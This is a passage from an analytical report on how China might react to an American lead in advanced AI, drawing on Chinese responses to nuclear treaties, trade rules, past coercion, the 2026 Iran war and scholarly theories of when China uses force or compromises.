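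These games cannot show what Chinese leaders would do. The people playing China draw on their own idea of China, and the organisers usually decide beforehand how powerful the AI is and who is winning. If every Western team playing China attacks the leading AI project, that may only mean that Western experts think China would. Abbe (2026), a monograph for American policymakers and officers, warns against this *mirror imaging*, the habit of assuming that others reason as we do. Abbe reviews research on how Chinese and Americans perceive their surroundings and each other's point of view, and finds both similarities and differences.

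A survey of foreign experts shows how unreliable such judgements can be. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) gave a hypothetical crisis to 799 experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and six Asian countries. While the crisis was kept private, the Americans were the most confident that China would back down. After the scenario introduced Chinese public opinion, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the Asian experts to raise their estimates of China's resolve. An American game could therefore portray China as weak or determined depending on whether the organisers include angry Chinese crowds.

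Chubb's survey also shows how rallying the public can harm China. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes how Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. But Chubb found that Chinese publicity was more likely to make the experts favour a military response, and hold firm against economic punishment, than to make them cautious. If Beijing used public anger over AI to seek better terms from Washington, Washington might toughen its terms instead.

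Games with Chinese players would be more useful, especially if separate Chinese and American teams played China in the same scenario. Any difference between their choices would roughly measure how much Western players project onto China. But Chinese officials playing in front of colleagues and foreigners would have good reason to act out their government's public position.

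## How earlier Western rules and coercion shaped Chinese policy

Beijing has often had to respond to rules that stronger states wrote. Those responses are in some ways better evidence of how it might treat a US-led order after advanced AI than surveys of Chinese internet users are. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, in which a few states held a dangerous technology, wanted to keep others from getting it, and offered a treaty. To compare that record with the AI plans, it helps to ask whether China had a say in the rules, whether they locked it into a weaker position than a rival, and what it gained by joining.

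### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three had already tested many weapons and could keep testing underground. China, which had no part in the talks, had not yet tested a bomb, and a first test is harder to carry out underground.

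The Chinese government denounced the treaty on 31 July as "a big fraud". It proposed instead that every country destroy its nuclear weapons, beginning with steps such as closing foreign military bases and ending all tests, including underground ones. These proposals would have required far greater concessions from the United States than from China. *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a later summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them but omits the phrase "a big fraud". In August, Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", and the State Department dismissed the charge as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

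Declassified documents show the Chinese were largely right about the American motive. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that in January 1963 President Kennedy told his National Security Council that "our primary purpose" in the treaty talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. The Chinese were wrong to think that Moscow had agreed to help. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and said a nuclear China would become "more restrained".

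The treaty also had a real safety purpose, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout. A Chinese official who knows this history could easily believe that American fears about AI are sincere and still suspect that an agreement based on those fears is meant to hold China back.

### The plans to attack China's nuclear sites

Kennedy considered force as well as a treaty. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave the Pentagon a list of ways to make China sign a test ban. The options included propaganda, sabotage by Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Burr and Richelson note that the chiefs also discussed incentives, such as more trade, food aid and membership in international organisations. In their covering memo, the chiefs called open force "unrealistic",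 because China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty, and because an attack without Soviet approval could lead to a wider war.

The planning went on anyway. On 31 July, the day of China's statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the chiefs for a plan to attack the nuclear programme with conventional bombs. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos, and Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. The chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

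Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did the most to weaken the case for an attack. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he compared four methods of attack:

- an American air raid
- an air raid by Taiwan
- sabotage by agents inside China
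- a parachute drop of saboteurs from Taiwan

He thought an attack might set China back four or five years. American intelligence might have missed some sites, China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson and his advisers kept open the options of attacking the nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons and of acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest in joint action. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

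American analysts had expected the bomb to contain plutonium, but it contained enriched uranium. They had mistaken the Baotou facility for a plutonium reactor and believed the Lanzhou plant, which was already making the uranium, was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that supplied the bomb. This supports the RAND objection that neither country is likely to know enough about the other's AI to justify a preventive attack.

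The outcome of this episode is less reassuring for Beijing than it seems. President Johnson was facing an election and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and Burr and Richelson say nobody can know what Kennedy would have done had he lived. Beijing could also have learned of the US discussions long before the archives opened. In the autumn of 1963, the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means".

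### From refusal to membership

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more favourable to China. It recognises only the five countries that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and China was one of them. Even so, China called the treaty discriminatory and did not join until 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

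Sha Zukang, who led China's arms control diplomacy in the 1990s, explained China's refusal to join the treaty in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He said other countries had negotiated it before the People's Republic had a seat at the United Nations, and asked, "Why should we join?" China also lost little by staying out, since it already had the bomb and could go on testing.

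The Non-Proliferation Treaty had not changed when China joined. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, links the decision to China's rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became an important way of dealing with the other major powers. China announced its decision in August 1991, a few months after France made a similar announcement (Los Angeles Times, *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*). China had been isolated since the killings around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, and staying out would have made it the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. *Why China joined the nuclear weapons club*, in The Conversation, notes that China got a place in return at the conferences where governments negotiate nuclear rules.

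In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. Sha says that Beijing decided at the last minute to support only a 25-year extension, and that he persuaded his superiors to reverse this after the delegation reached New York. More than 90 of the 178 members already sponsored indefinite extension, many of them poor countries friendly to China. He argued that opposing them would be politically wrong for a government that counts itself among the developing countries. He also warned that with a 25-year limit, other states would know when they could legally have a bomb.

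Sha gives himself the leading role in this story and misremembers the year China joined, so the details need confirmation. If the outline is right, senior officials cared who sponsored a rule, much as the people in Gruffydd-Jones's experiment cared about a critic's nationality. Washington had worked for that support, sending an envoy to about 100 capitals. Beijing would probably find it harder to call an AI agreement a "Cold War playbook" if most developing countries had already signed it.

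The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It was the first major disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report sympathetic to Beijing from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. Late in the talks, Chinese negotiators held out for protection against the misuse of on-site inspections and for a rule that the treaty would take effect only when every country capable of testing had joined.

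China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although the ban left it with less knowledge from testing than the United States. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. CISAC explains that China already had an effective force for self-defence and wanted peaceful surroundings for economic growth. The treaty also did not limit the number of warheads, which China has since increased. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so it is still not in force. The United States has since said it suspects China of carrying out small tests, which China denies.

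China remained suspicious of these treaties after joining them. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that non-proliferation should not serve as "a tool to hamper the peaceful application of science and technology", and has raised this objection to American-led controls on high-tech exports.

### Trade rules and a ruling on the sea

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 after 15 years of negotiation. It had not helped write most of the rules, and it accepted stricter terms than existing members had. For 15 years, for example, other members could treat it as a non-market economy when they accused its companies of selling below cost. In exchange it got secure access to foreign markets, which let it catch up economically. Its exports grew about sevenfold in ten years.

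In 2016 an international tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. The tribunal was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had helped negotiate. China refused to take part in the case, declared the ruling "null and void" and did not comply with it, but stayed in the convention. The United States, which has never joined the convention, told China to comply.

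| Rule | China's voice | Frozen below a rival? | What joining or complying offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | None | Yes, before its first bomb | Very little | Refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | No, and it ranked above most states in law | A place in nuclear diplomacy | Refused, then joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive test ban | Throughout the talks | Yes, in testing experience | Better relations with other powers | Signed and announced an end to testing, but has not ratified |
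| World Trade Organization | Mainly over its own terms | No | Secure export markets | Joined in 2001 |
| South China Sea ruling | In the convention, but it boycotted the tribunal | No, but it lost its main claim | Very little | Rejected |

Having a say in the rules seems to have mattered less to China than its complaints suggest. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had no part in drafting, and rejected a ruling under a convention it had helped to write. It also sometimes accepted inferior terms, as it did with the comprehensive test ban and the trade rules. China refused when compliance would have meant giving up something it considered vital, such as the bomb or its territorial claims. It accepted lower status when it already had what it needed for its safety and could expect to grow richer. This pattern is easy to find after the fact, though, because almost anything China refuses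 to give up can be called vital.

Anthropic's plan for 2028 most resembles the 1963 test ban treaty, because it would restrict China before China has the technology and would offer China little. Amodei's proposals for mutual limits are closer to the comprehensive test ban, except that China would still be under chip controls when it signed. None of the American plans resembles China's admission to the World Trade Organization, whose members accepted that China would become stronger.

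When China resisted inspections in the 1990s and the tribunal in 2016, it objected to outsiders deciding what happened on territory it regarded as its own. This suggests it would raise the same objection to an AI agreement that depended on foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, or on rulings Beijing could not block, even if American laboratories accepted identical terms.

### The coercion that Chinese accounts cite

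Chinese accounts often explain later policies as responses to American bullying. The evidence for this is strongest for the nuclear weapons programme. Mao authorised a full programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan in which American leaders publicly discussed using nuclear weapons. According to Burr and Richelson, a second crisis in 1958 and the stationing of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him that he had been right. He also wanted the prestige of having the bomb.

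The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, blamed the "ever increasing nuclear threat posed by the United States". It announced that China would never use nuclear weapons first and said its aim was to break the nuclear monopoly. It said of the nuclear powers: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." American officials privately accepted part of this. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, said a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

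The origin of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is less well documented. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and Washington refused to apologise. Many Chinese accounts say the United States also cut off the ship's access to GPS, the US system, and that this humiliation led China to build BeiDou.

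The inspection happened, but there is no public proof of the GPS part of the story. A Chinese engineer had proposed a satellite navigation system in 1983, ten years before the incident, and the government approved one in 1994. A similar story, that American interference with GPS sent Chinese missiles off course near Taiwan in 1996, also rests on later recollections. Even if neither story is true, China had good reason to worry about GPS, because the system belonged to the American military, which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. European governments also built their own system, though the United States had not coerced them.

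China's space station is another case in which the policy came before the grievance. In 1992 China's leaders approved a crewed space programme that was to end in a station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA, the American space agency, from working directly with China without special approval, and Chinese accounts often present the station as a response to this exclusion. The exclusion may have strengthened China's commitment to building its own station and removed the alternative of joining someone else's.

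In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said outdated maps had led to a targeting error, apologised and paid compensation. Many Chinese people never believed this explanation. Later Chinese military accounts describe orders to speed up work on advanced weapons, which is some evidence that the bombing affected policy, although the army had been modernising since the Gulf War of 1991. Yet six months after the bombing, Beijing agreed with Washington on terms for entering the World Trade Organization, because it thought the deal would make China richer.

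In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) traces American efforts to hold back Chinese science to the sanctions of 1989. Di claims only that the chip sanctions backfired, but Kulacki mentions analysts who think these broader efforts sped up Chinese progress. He admits that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions.

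### The "century of humiliation"

Chinese schools place these episodes in a longer story about the "century of humiliation", which ran from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. Foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and, under what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties", took territory, controlled its tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. Textbooks teach that China suffered because it was weak and technologically backward, and that the Party ended the suffering.

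The events happened, but the Party's emphasis on them has changed over time. Under Mao, textbooks gave more space to class struggle and revolutionary victory. After the protests of 1989, the Party began a patriotic education campaign that centred on foreign aggression and spread the story through museums, memorials and films. Xi introduced his "Chinese dream" slogan in 2012 at a museum exhibition on this history, and a law on patriotic education took effect in 2024.

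Chinese officials also explain the country's nuclear weapons as a response to past coercion. A Chinese government statement circulated at the United Nations in 1996 says that "historical circumstances compelled China" to build the bomb, then describes what China had gone through for more than a century. In July 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again said that China "was compelled" to build it. The wording has hardly changed in sixty years, so it is weak evidence of what China's present leaders fear.

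This history affects which agreements Chinese leaders could defend at home. People who learned about unequal treaties at school would recognise one in a plan that gives China medicine and growth in return for permanent second place, or that sends inspectors only to Chinese laboratories. But the history does not require leaders to fight, and Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that officials can also use it to win support for diplomacy.

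### What Chinese analysts took from the Iran war

The American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026, about two months after US forces removed the leader of Venezuela. It gave Chinese analysts new evidence about American intentions and power.

*China's military lessons and strategic posture in the Iran war* (Deepak, 2026) discusses a list of lessons that China Military Bugle, an X account linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published on 3 March. One was a warning against "blind faith in peace". Experts told The Cipher Brief that this referred to Iran's negotiations with Washington before the attack. Shen Dingli, a scholar of international relations in Shanghai, thought the writer wanted Chinese people to "trust nobody". China blocks X, so the message may have been mainly for foreigners.

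Other writers stressed American weakness. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from a Singapore research school, summarises their views. Analysts at the government-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations thought the opening air campaign succeeded but lost its effect as Iran resisted and moved to close the Strait of Hormuz. The state news agency described Trump as suited to quick operations rather than long wars. Yan Xuetong, whom Chatham House counts among those who expect American power to last, forecast that China would gain influence over America's partners. An analyst in The Star's *What is the war on Iran teaching China* (2026) noted that the US was slow to replace its munitions and had moved missile defences out of Asia.

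American wars have changed Chinese military policy before. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) traces China's reorganisation of its regional commands in 2015 and 2016 partly to the Iraq War. PLA researchers have also studied how the United States fought in the Iran war. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) finds that they mostly saw confirmation of ideas they already held, such as the value of cheap drones that use up expensive interceptors. They paid close attention to American use of AI to select targets. Kuang Lasheng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that the targeting worked because years of spying had supplied good data, and that even powerful algorithms are of little use with outdated information.

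Two scholars at China's National Defense University listed data centres alongside ports, pipelines and power plants as targets whose loss can weaken an army. In May, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security argued that commercial data centres are increasingly physical targets because of AI's military uses. Chinese planners may therefore see data centres as less harmless than Rendall and colleagues assume. However, these texts are about attacks during a war, and Breaking Defense cautions that they do not prove any change in doctrine.

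These lessons have opposite effects on the fear of American AI. A leader who saw Washington attack a country it had been negotiating with would probably think it more likely to use an AI breakthrough against China. If he also saw Iran hold out, he might expect the breakthrough to help Washington less. Together, the lessons make a firm stand in negotiations more likely than a desperate attack. In its own forecast, RSIS also expects a harder Chinese line on security. Fulcrum reports that some Chinese analysts see an advantage over Taiwan, but argues that the army's reorganisation, China's economic exposure and the risk of nuclear escalation limit what Beijing would try.

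In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. It had decided against bombing China's in 1964. Neither Breaking Defense nor RSIS reports Chinese analysts drawing an obvious conclusion, that a country should get a nuclear deterrent before the United States decides to attack. This may be because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

### How far the comparison holds

Five sets of rules are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not fully independent of one another. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed the comprehensive test ban and entered the World Trade Organization within ten years, when its leaders put economic growth first and wanted to end the country's isolation. It rejected the treaties of the 1960s under Mao and the tribunal's ruling under Xi. The leadership of the time may explain China's choices just as well as the rules' terms do, and Xi would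 be the one to answer an AI proposal.

China was also far weaker in most of these cases than it is now. In 1963 it was poor, had no nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its only powerful ally. Today it has a growing nuclear arsenal, controls minerals that American industry needs, and is months behind the United States in AI. It can refuse bad terms with less harm to itself than before, though it has less reason to fear that a limited agreement would leave it defenceless.

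Being behind the United States was probably easier for China to accept in nuclear weapons than it would be in AI. A modest number of warheads that could survive an attack protected China even though the American arsenal was many times larger. Nobody knows whether the second-best AI would protect it in the same way. If Chinese leaders came to think it would not, their signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 would be a poor guide to what they would accept now.

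## When China has used force and when it has compromised

Since 1949 China has fought the United States in Korea, India in the Himalayas, the Soviet Union on a river island, and Vietnam on land and at sea. It has also settled its borders with most of its neighbours by giving up claims to land. Scholars disagree about why Chinese leaders fought in some disputes and compromised in others, and their explanations lead to different forecasts of what China would do if it thought the United States was extending its lead in AI.

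### Four explanations

Thomas Christensen, in *Windows and War* (2006), applies the logic of preventive action to wars China has fought. He argues that Beijing tends to fight when it can still act with bearable losses but expects the chance to pass. Leaders in that position may attack even a stronger enemy, because they expect a later fight to go worse. In *What Will Drive China to War?* (The Atlantic, 2021), Michael Beckley and Hal Brands cite Christensen for the claim that China attacks when "it worries its enemies are closing in". In The Wire China's *Hal Brands On Navigating America's Danger Zone With China* (2022), Brands compares China with Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second. If Brands is right, a widening American lead in AI would make China more dangerous in general.

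Taylor Fravel of MIT has a narrower theory. His *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008) examines the 23 territorial disputes China had between 1949 and 2005. China used force in six and offered concessions in 17. These groups overlap, because China fought over its eastern border with the Soviet Union and its border with Vietnam and later settled both. They also leave out the dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, where China had done neither.

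Fravel wanted decisions that China's top leaders had clearly made, so he mostly counts operations by at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, and he finds 16. The six disputes are not a complete list of China's wars, because he leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which was not mainly about territory, and the Korean War, which falls outside his subject.

He attributes China's use of force to declining *bargaining power*, which depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how much military force it can bring to the area. On land, China fought only neighbours strong enough to threaten its claims. Elsewhere it fought over places where it held little or nothing, such as Taiwan and the islands of the South China Sea. In most cases the other side had recently improved its position, for instance by moving in troops. China was more sensitive to this when the land was important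 and when it had other troubles at home or abroad. It seized less than 3% of the territory it contested, which fits an effort to stop its bargaining power from declining better than a plan of conquest.

Fravel credits Christensen with influencing him, but he focuses on China's position in a particular dispute, while Christensen focuses on its overall position in the world. By Fravel's reasoning, an American lead in AI would make China more likely to use force only if Chinese leaders saw it weakening their position in a specific dispute, most obviously the one over Taiwan.

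Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard counted China's militarized disputes from 1949 to 1992, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. He found that China got into more disputes than most major powers, though fewer than the United States, and tended to use more violence once involved. Territory was the most common cause. He also found that China was more likely to get into disputes when the standing it thought it deserved was well above the standing others gave it. A US-led order that put China permanently second would widen that gap.

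Ketian Zhang (2019) studied how China coerced its neighbours in the South China Sea between 1990 and 2015. She argues that Beijing weighs its need to look resolute against the economic cost and the risk of *geopolitical backlash*, in which other countries band together against it. The economic cost depends on how much China needs the target country as a market or supplier. China coerces when it badly needs to look resolute and the economic cost is low. If the need and the economic cost are both high, it coerces only over the most important issues. When it fears a backlash, it uses trade bans or coast guard ships instead of the navy. It often aims to deter other countries that are watching.

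Zhang finds that China used military coercion in the 1990s, when it was weak, refrained from coercion between 2000 and 2006, and then relied mostly on non-military coercion even as its navy grew quickly. In 2012, for example, China banned imports of Philippine bananas during a dispute over a shoal.

Coercing the United States would be expensive for China because America is a large customer. Zhang's theory therefore predicts that China would coerce it over AI only if Beijing considered the issue vital, and then by economic or covert means. Export controls weaken this restraint a little because they have already cut China off from some American chips, leaving it with less trade to lose.

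### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American-led United Nations forces drove it out by October. President Harry Truman then ordered them to continue north and unify the country. Their advance toward China's border alarmed Beijing, according to *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026).

Mao was concerned about Taiwan as well as the border. The US Navy had moved into the Taiwan Strait in June, which delayed his plan to take the island. On 13 October, he warned his premier, Zhou Enlai, in a telegram that an enemy on the Yalu River would tie down a Chinese army and control the electricity supply of southern Manchuria, where much of China's heavy industry was. This is the reasoning Christensen describes, that the threat would be permanent and harder to fight later.

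Chinese leaders tried to limit the risk even as they went to war with a nuclear power. On 3 October Zhou told the Indian ambassador that China would act if American troops crossed into North Korea, but Washington thought he was bluffing. *China's Road to the Korean War* (Chen, 1994) recounts that the soldiers went as "Chinese People's Volunteers", so China was not formally at war with the United States. After the first clashes, the Chinese troops pulled back for about three weeks. Historians disagree about whether Mao meant this as a last warning or a trap. The UN forces kept advancing, and China attacked in strength in late November. By Beijing's count, nearly 200,000 Chinese soldiers died in the war.

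Chen's book complicates the view that China acted purely in defence. He argues that Mao was leaning towards intervention in the summer, before American troops entered North Korea, and that he hoped a war would rally the country behind the revolution and raise China's standing. If so, an American promise to stay away from the Yalu might not have kept China out of the war.

NDU Press (2013), the publisher of the US National Defense University, traces China's habit of warning before using force through Korea, the war with India and the dispute with the Soviet Union. Such warnings are useful to an adversary only if it believes them. In a dispute over AI, Washington would probably struggle to recognise them, because Chinese officials already use strong language about containment routinely.

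### The Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. The Soviet Union then had around 10,000 nuclear warheads, and China had very few.

China's position had been getting worse for several years. After border talks stalled in 1964, Moscow doubled its infantry divisions in the Soviet Far East and Mongolia, and from early 1967 Soviet patrols became more aggressive. In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia to remove a communist government it disliked. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and Fravel writes that its leaders thought Moscow wanted to exploit the upheaval.

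Chinese leaders seem to have expected that a sharp attack in a remote place would make the Soviets more careful. Moscow responded with heavy artillery two weeks after the attack, struck a Chinese unit in Xinjiang in August, and let foreign governments know that it was considering a strike on China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. Five years earlier, American officials had raised much the same idea with the Soviet ambassador. In October, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack, and the army went on alert and dispersed its forces.

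By then, China had agreed to resume border talks. The Soviets kept adding troops in the 1970s but patrolled less aggressively, and China moved reserves north. Mao also turned to the United States, which led to President Nixon's visit in 1972. Within three years, Chinese leaders had responded to the Soviet threat with an ambush, negotiations and a partnership with another enemy.

China's ambush of Soviet soldiers at Zhenbao was limited, but Moscow did not treat it that way. If China tried to discourage American AI development with small acts of sabotage, Washington might likewise treat them as something larger. Nuclear weapons did not stop China from attacking a superpower's soldiers at Zhenbao, though they may explain why neither country invaded the other.

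### The Taiwan Strait, 1995 and 1996

Between 1989 and 1994, as Taiwan became a democracy, support for independence there rose from 8% to 27%. Washington sold the island 150 fighter aircraft in 1992, and in May 1995 it gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, a month after assuring Beijing that it would not. Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was encouraging Taiwan to separate permanently.

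China held large exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in the summer of 1995 and again just before the island's presidential election in March 1996. The March tests effectively blockaded Taiwan's two main ports. Fravel calls this a borderline case of using force because Beijing announced the target areas in advance and did not attack the island or its forces. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and President Lee Teng-hui won the election easily.

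All four explanations can account for the crisis, so the fighter sale is a better test of them. The sale directly weakened China's military position and was the largest American arms sale to Taiwan since 1979. China fired no missiles in response, but did fire them almost three years later over a visa. Chinese leaders evidently worried more about what the visa implied for American policy than about the aircraft. Similarly, an obvious breach of an American promise to share AI's benefits might provoke more anger than another year of quiet progress in the laboratories.

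### Whether force worked

Fravel traces several other uses of force to declining bargaining power. The results varied:

| Date | What was getting worse for China | What China did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | The United States was arming Taiwan and discussing a defence treaty | Shelled Jinmen, a coastal island, and later seized the Dachen Islands | Washington and Taipei signed the treaty in December 1954 |
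| 1958 | American forces on Taiwan had grown, and talks with Washington had stalled | Shelled Jinmen and Mazu | American support for Taiwan gradually declined |
| 1962 | India was setting up dozens of posts on disputed land | Attacked along the border, then withdrew | Another clash in 1967, then nearly two decades of calm |
| 1974 | Rivals were occupying islands and looking for oil | Took the rest of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam | China has held them since |
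| 1988 | Rivals had occupied 15 more reefs and islets in the Spratly Islands since 1980 | Occupied six | China gained its first foothold there |

In July 1954, Mao told the Politburo that China had to find ways to "destroy the possibility" of a defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan. China's shelling of islands held by Taiwan failed to prevent the treaty and may have hastened it. Force worked best when China could take the disputed place and keep it, or when it won quickly and then stopped, as it did against India in 1962. A Chinese diplomat recalled that Mao expected that attack to "create ten years of stability on the border". Neither approach would work well against an American lead in AI. China cannot seize the lead as it could territory, and if it stopped after one successful act of sabotage, the laboratories could rebuild.

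Much of the evidence of Chinese leaders' thinking comes from official chronicles and participants' memoirs. Several have "counterattack in self-defense" in their titles, so the writers had an obvious interest in portraying China as pushed too far. The deployments and treaties they complain about were real, but Chinese leaders may not have been reluctant to fight.

### When a worsening position did not lead to force

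China's position has also worsened many times without China using force. In 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen in the Paracels and expelled them from several islands. China did not respond because its navy was too weak. In the early 1970s the Philippines and South Vietnam occupied 11 islands and reefs in the Spratlys. China held none there and waited until 1988 to move in, probably partly because its navy was improving in the meantime.

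In three crises over Taiwan, American reassurance seems to have helped. During the famine of 1962, Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler, prepared to attack the mainland, and China moved five divisions to the coast. The American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that Washington had "no intention of supporting any attack", and the crisis passed. In 1999 and 2002, after Taiwanese presidents made statements that sounded like declarations of independence, the United States quickly repeated that it did not support independence. Beijing protested loudly but did not use force.

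The Senkaku Islands are a hard case, since China holds none of them and has a weak claim. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, Fravel (2016) finds that China kept a low profile there until 2010, then escalated when Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat and again when the Japanese government bought three of the islands in 2012. China increased its patrols but fired no shots, and the dispute had settled into a routine by late 2013. The lack of fighting may be due to the American alliance with Japan, the harm fighting would do to trade, or the islands' small value. Fravel observes that it is hard to say why something did not happen when several explanations fit.

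Trouble at home has often made China more willing to compromise. Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) finds that China's leaders compromised in border disputes after the revolt in Tibet, the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang. They offered land in return for calm borders and their neighbours' help. MIT Center for International Studies' *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors' territorial integrity* (2020) notes that China has not reopened any of these settlements, even with countries that are now far weaker. This is some evidence that Beijing keeps agreements it finds useful.

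In 1962, though, the same crisis after the Great Leap Forward that led China to compromise with North Korea, Mongolia and others made it more willing to fight India. Zhou said that foreign enemies were exploiting China's "dire straits". China's response seems to have depended on whether its leaders thought a neighbour could help or was taking advantage of the crisis. If the Chinese economy were in trouble and the United States tightened its chip controls, Beijing would almost certainly see Washington as taking advantage.

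Fravel's forecasts have held up less well than his account of the past. In 2008 he thought China had effectively neutralised its disputes with India and in the Spratlys. China has since built large artificial islands with runways in the Spratlys, and in 2020 its soldiers killed 20 Indian troops in a fight with clubs and stones. The introduction to China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy* says China has increasingly used military and paramilitary forces to improve its position in old disputes, while presenting this as self-defence. China has also held several large exercises around Taiwan since 2022. Most of this is still short of battle, as Zhang would expect, but it is more military than the pattern she found up to 2015.

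### The nuclear build-up

In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, up from the low 200s in its 2020 report, and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also thought production had slowed. China publishes no figures, so these estimates rely on satellite images and other intelligence. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. In 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts.

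Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thinks the main cause of China's nuclear buildup is political. In his account, Xi and the people around him came to believe that the United States was determined to block China's rise and perhaps to bring down the Party. They hoped a much larger arsenal would make Washington accept China and treat it with more respect. They saw the weapons as a general source of strength, so they did not need a detailed plan for using them. If he is right, arguments about how many warheads China strictly needs will not persuade Xi to stop.

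The usual military explanation is that China fears losing its ability to retaliate. To use invented numbers, suppose an American strike could destroy 95% of the Chinese warheads able to reach the United States, and missile defences could stop ten of the rest. If China had 200 warheads, ten would survive and none would get through. If it had 1,000, 50 would survive and 40 would get through. But if better sensors and AI let the United States destroy 99%, only ten of the 1,000 would survive, and missile defences could stop them all.

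Status and bureaucratic interest may also have contributed. In 2012 Xi told the missile force that it supported China's standing as a major power. The force became a full military service, the Rocket Force, at the end of 2015, and its officers and suppliers gained from a larger budget. But Xi has removed several of its commanders in corruption cases since 2023, so the force is very unlikely to have forced the policy on him.

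Zhao's explanation best accounts for the timing. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, but China's arsenal grew slowly until relations collapsed in the late 2010s. China's fear for its ability to retaliate better explains the form of the build-up, since China has invested in early warning and silos, which would help it fire before American missiles arrived. The two explanations support each other, because a leader who thought the United States was becoming more hostile would worry more about an American first strike.

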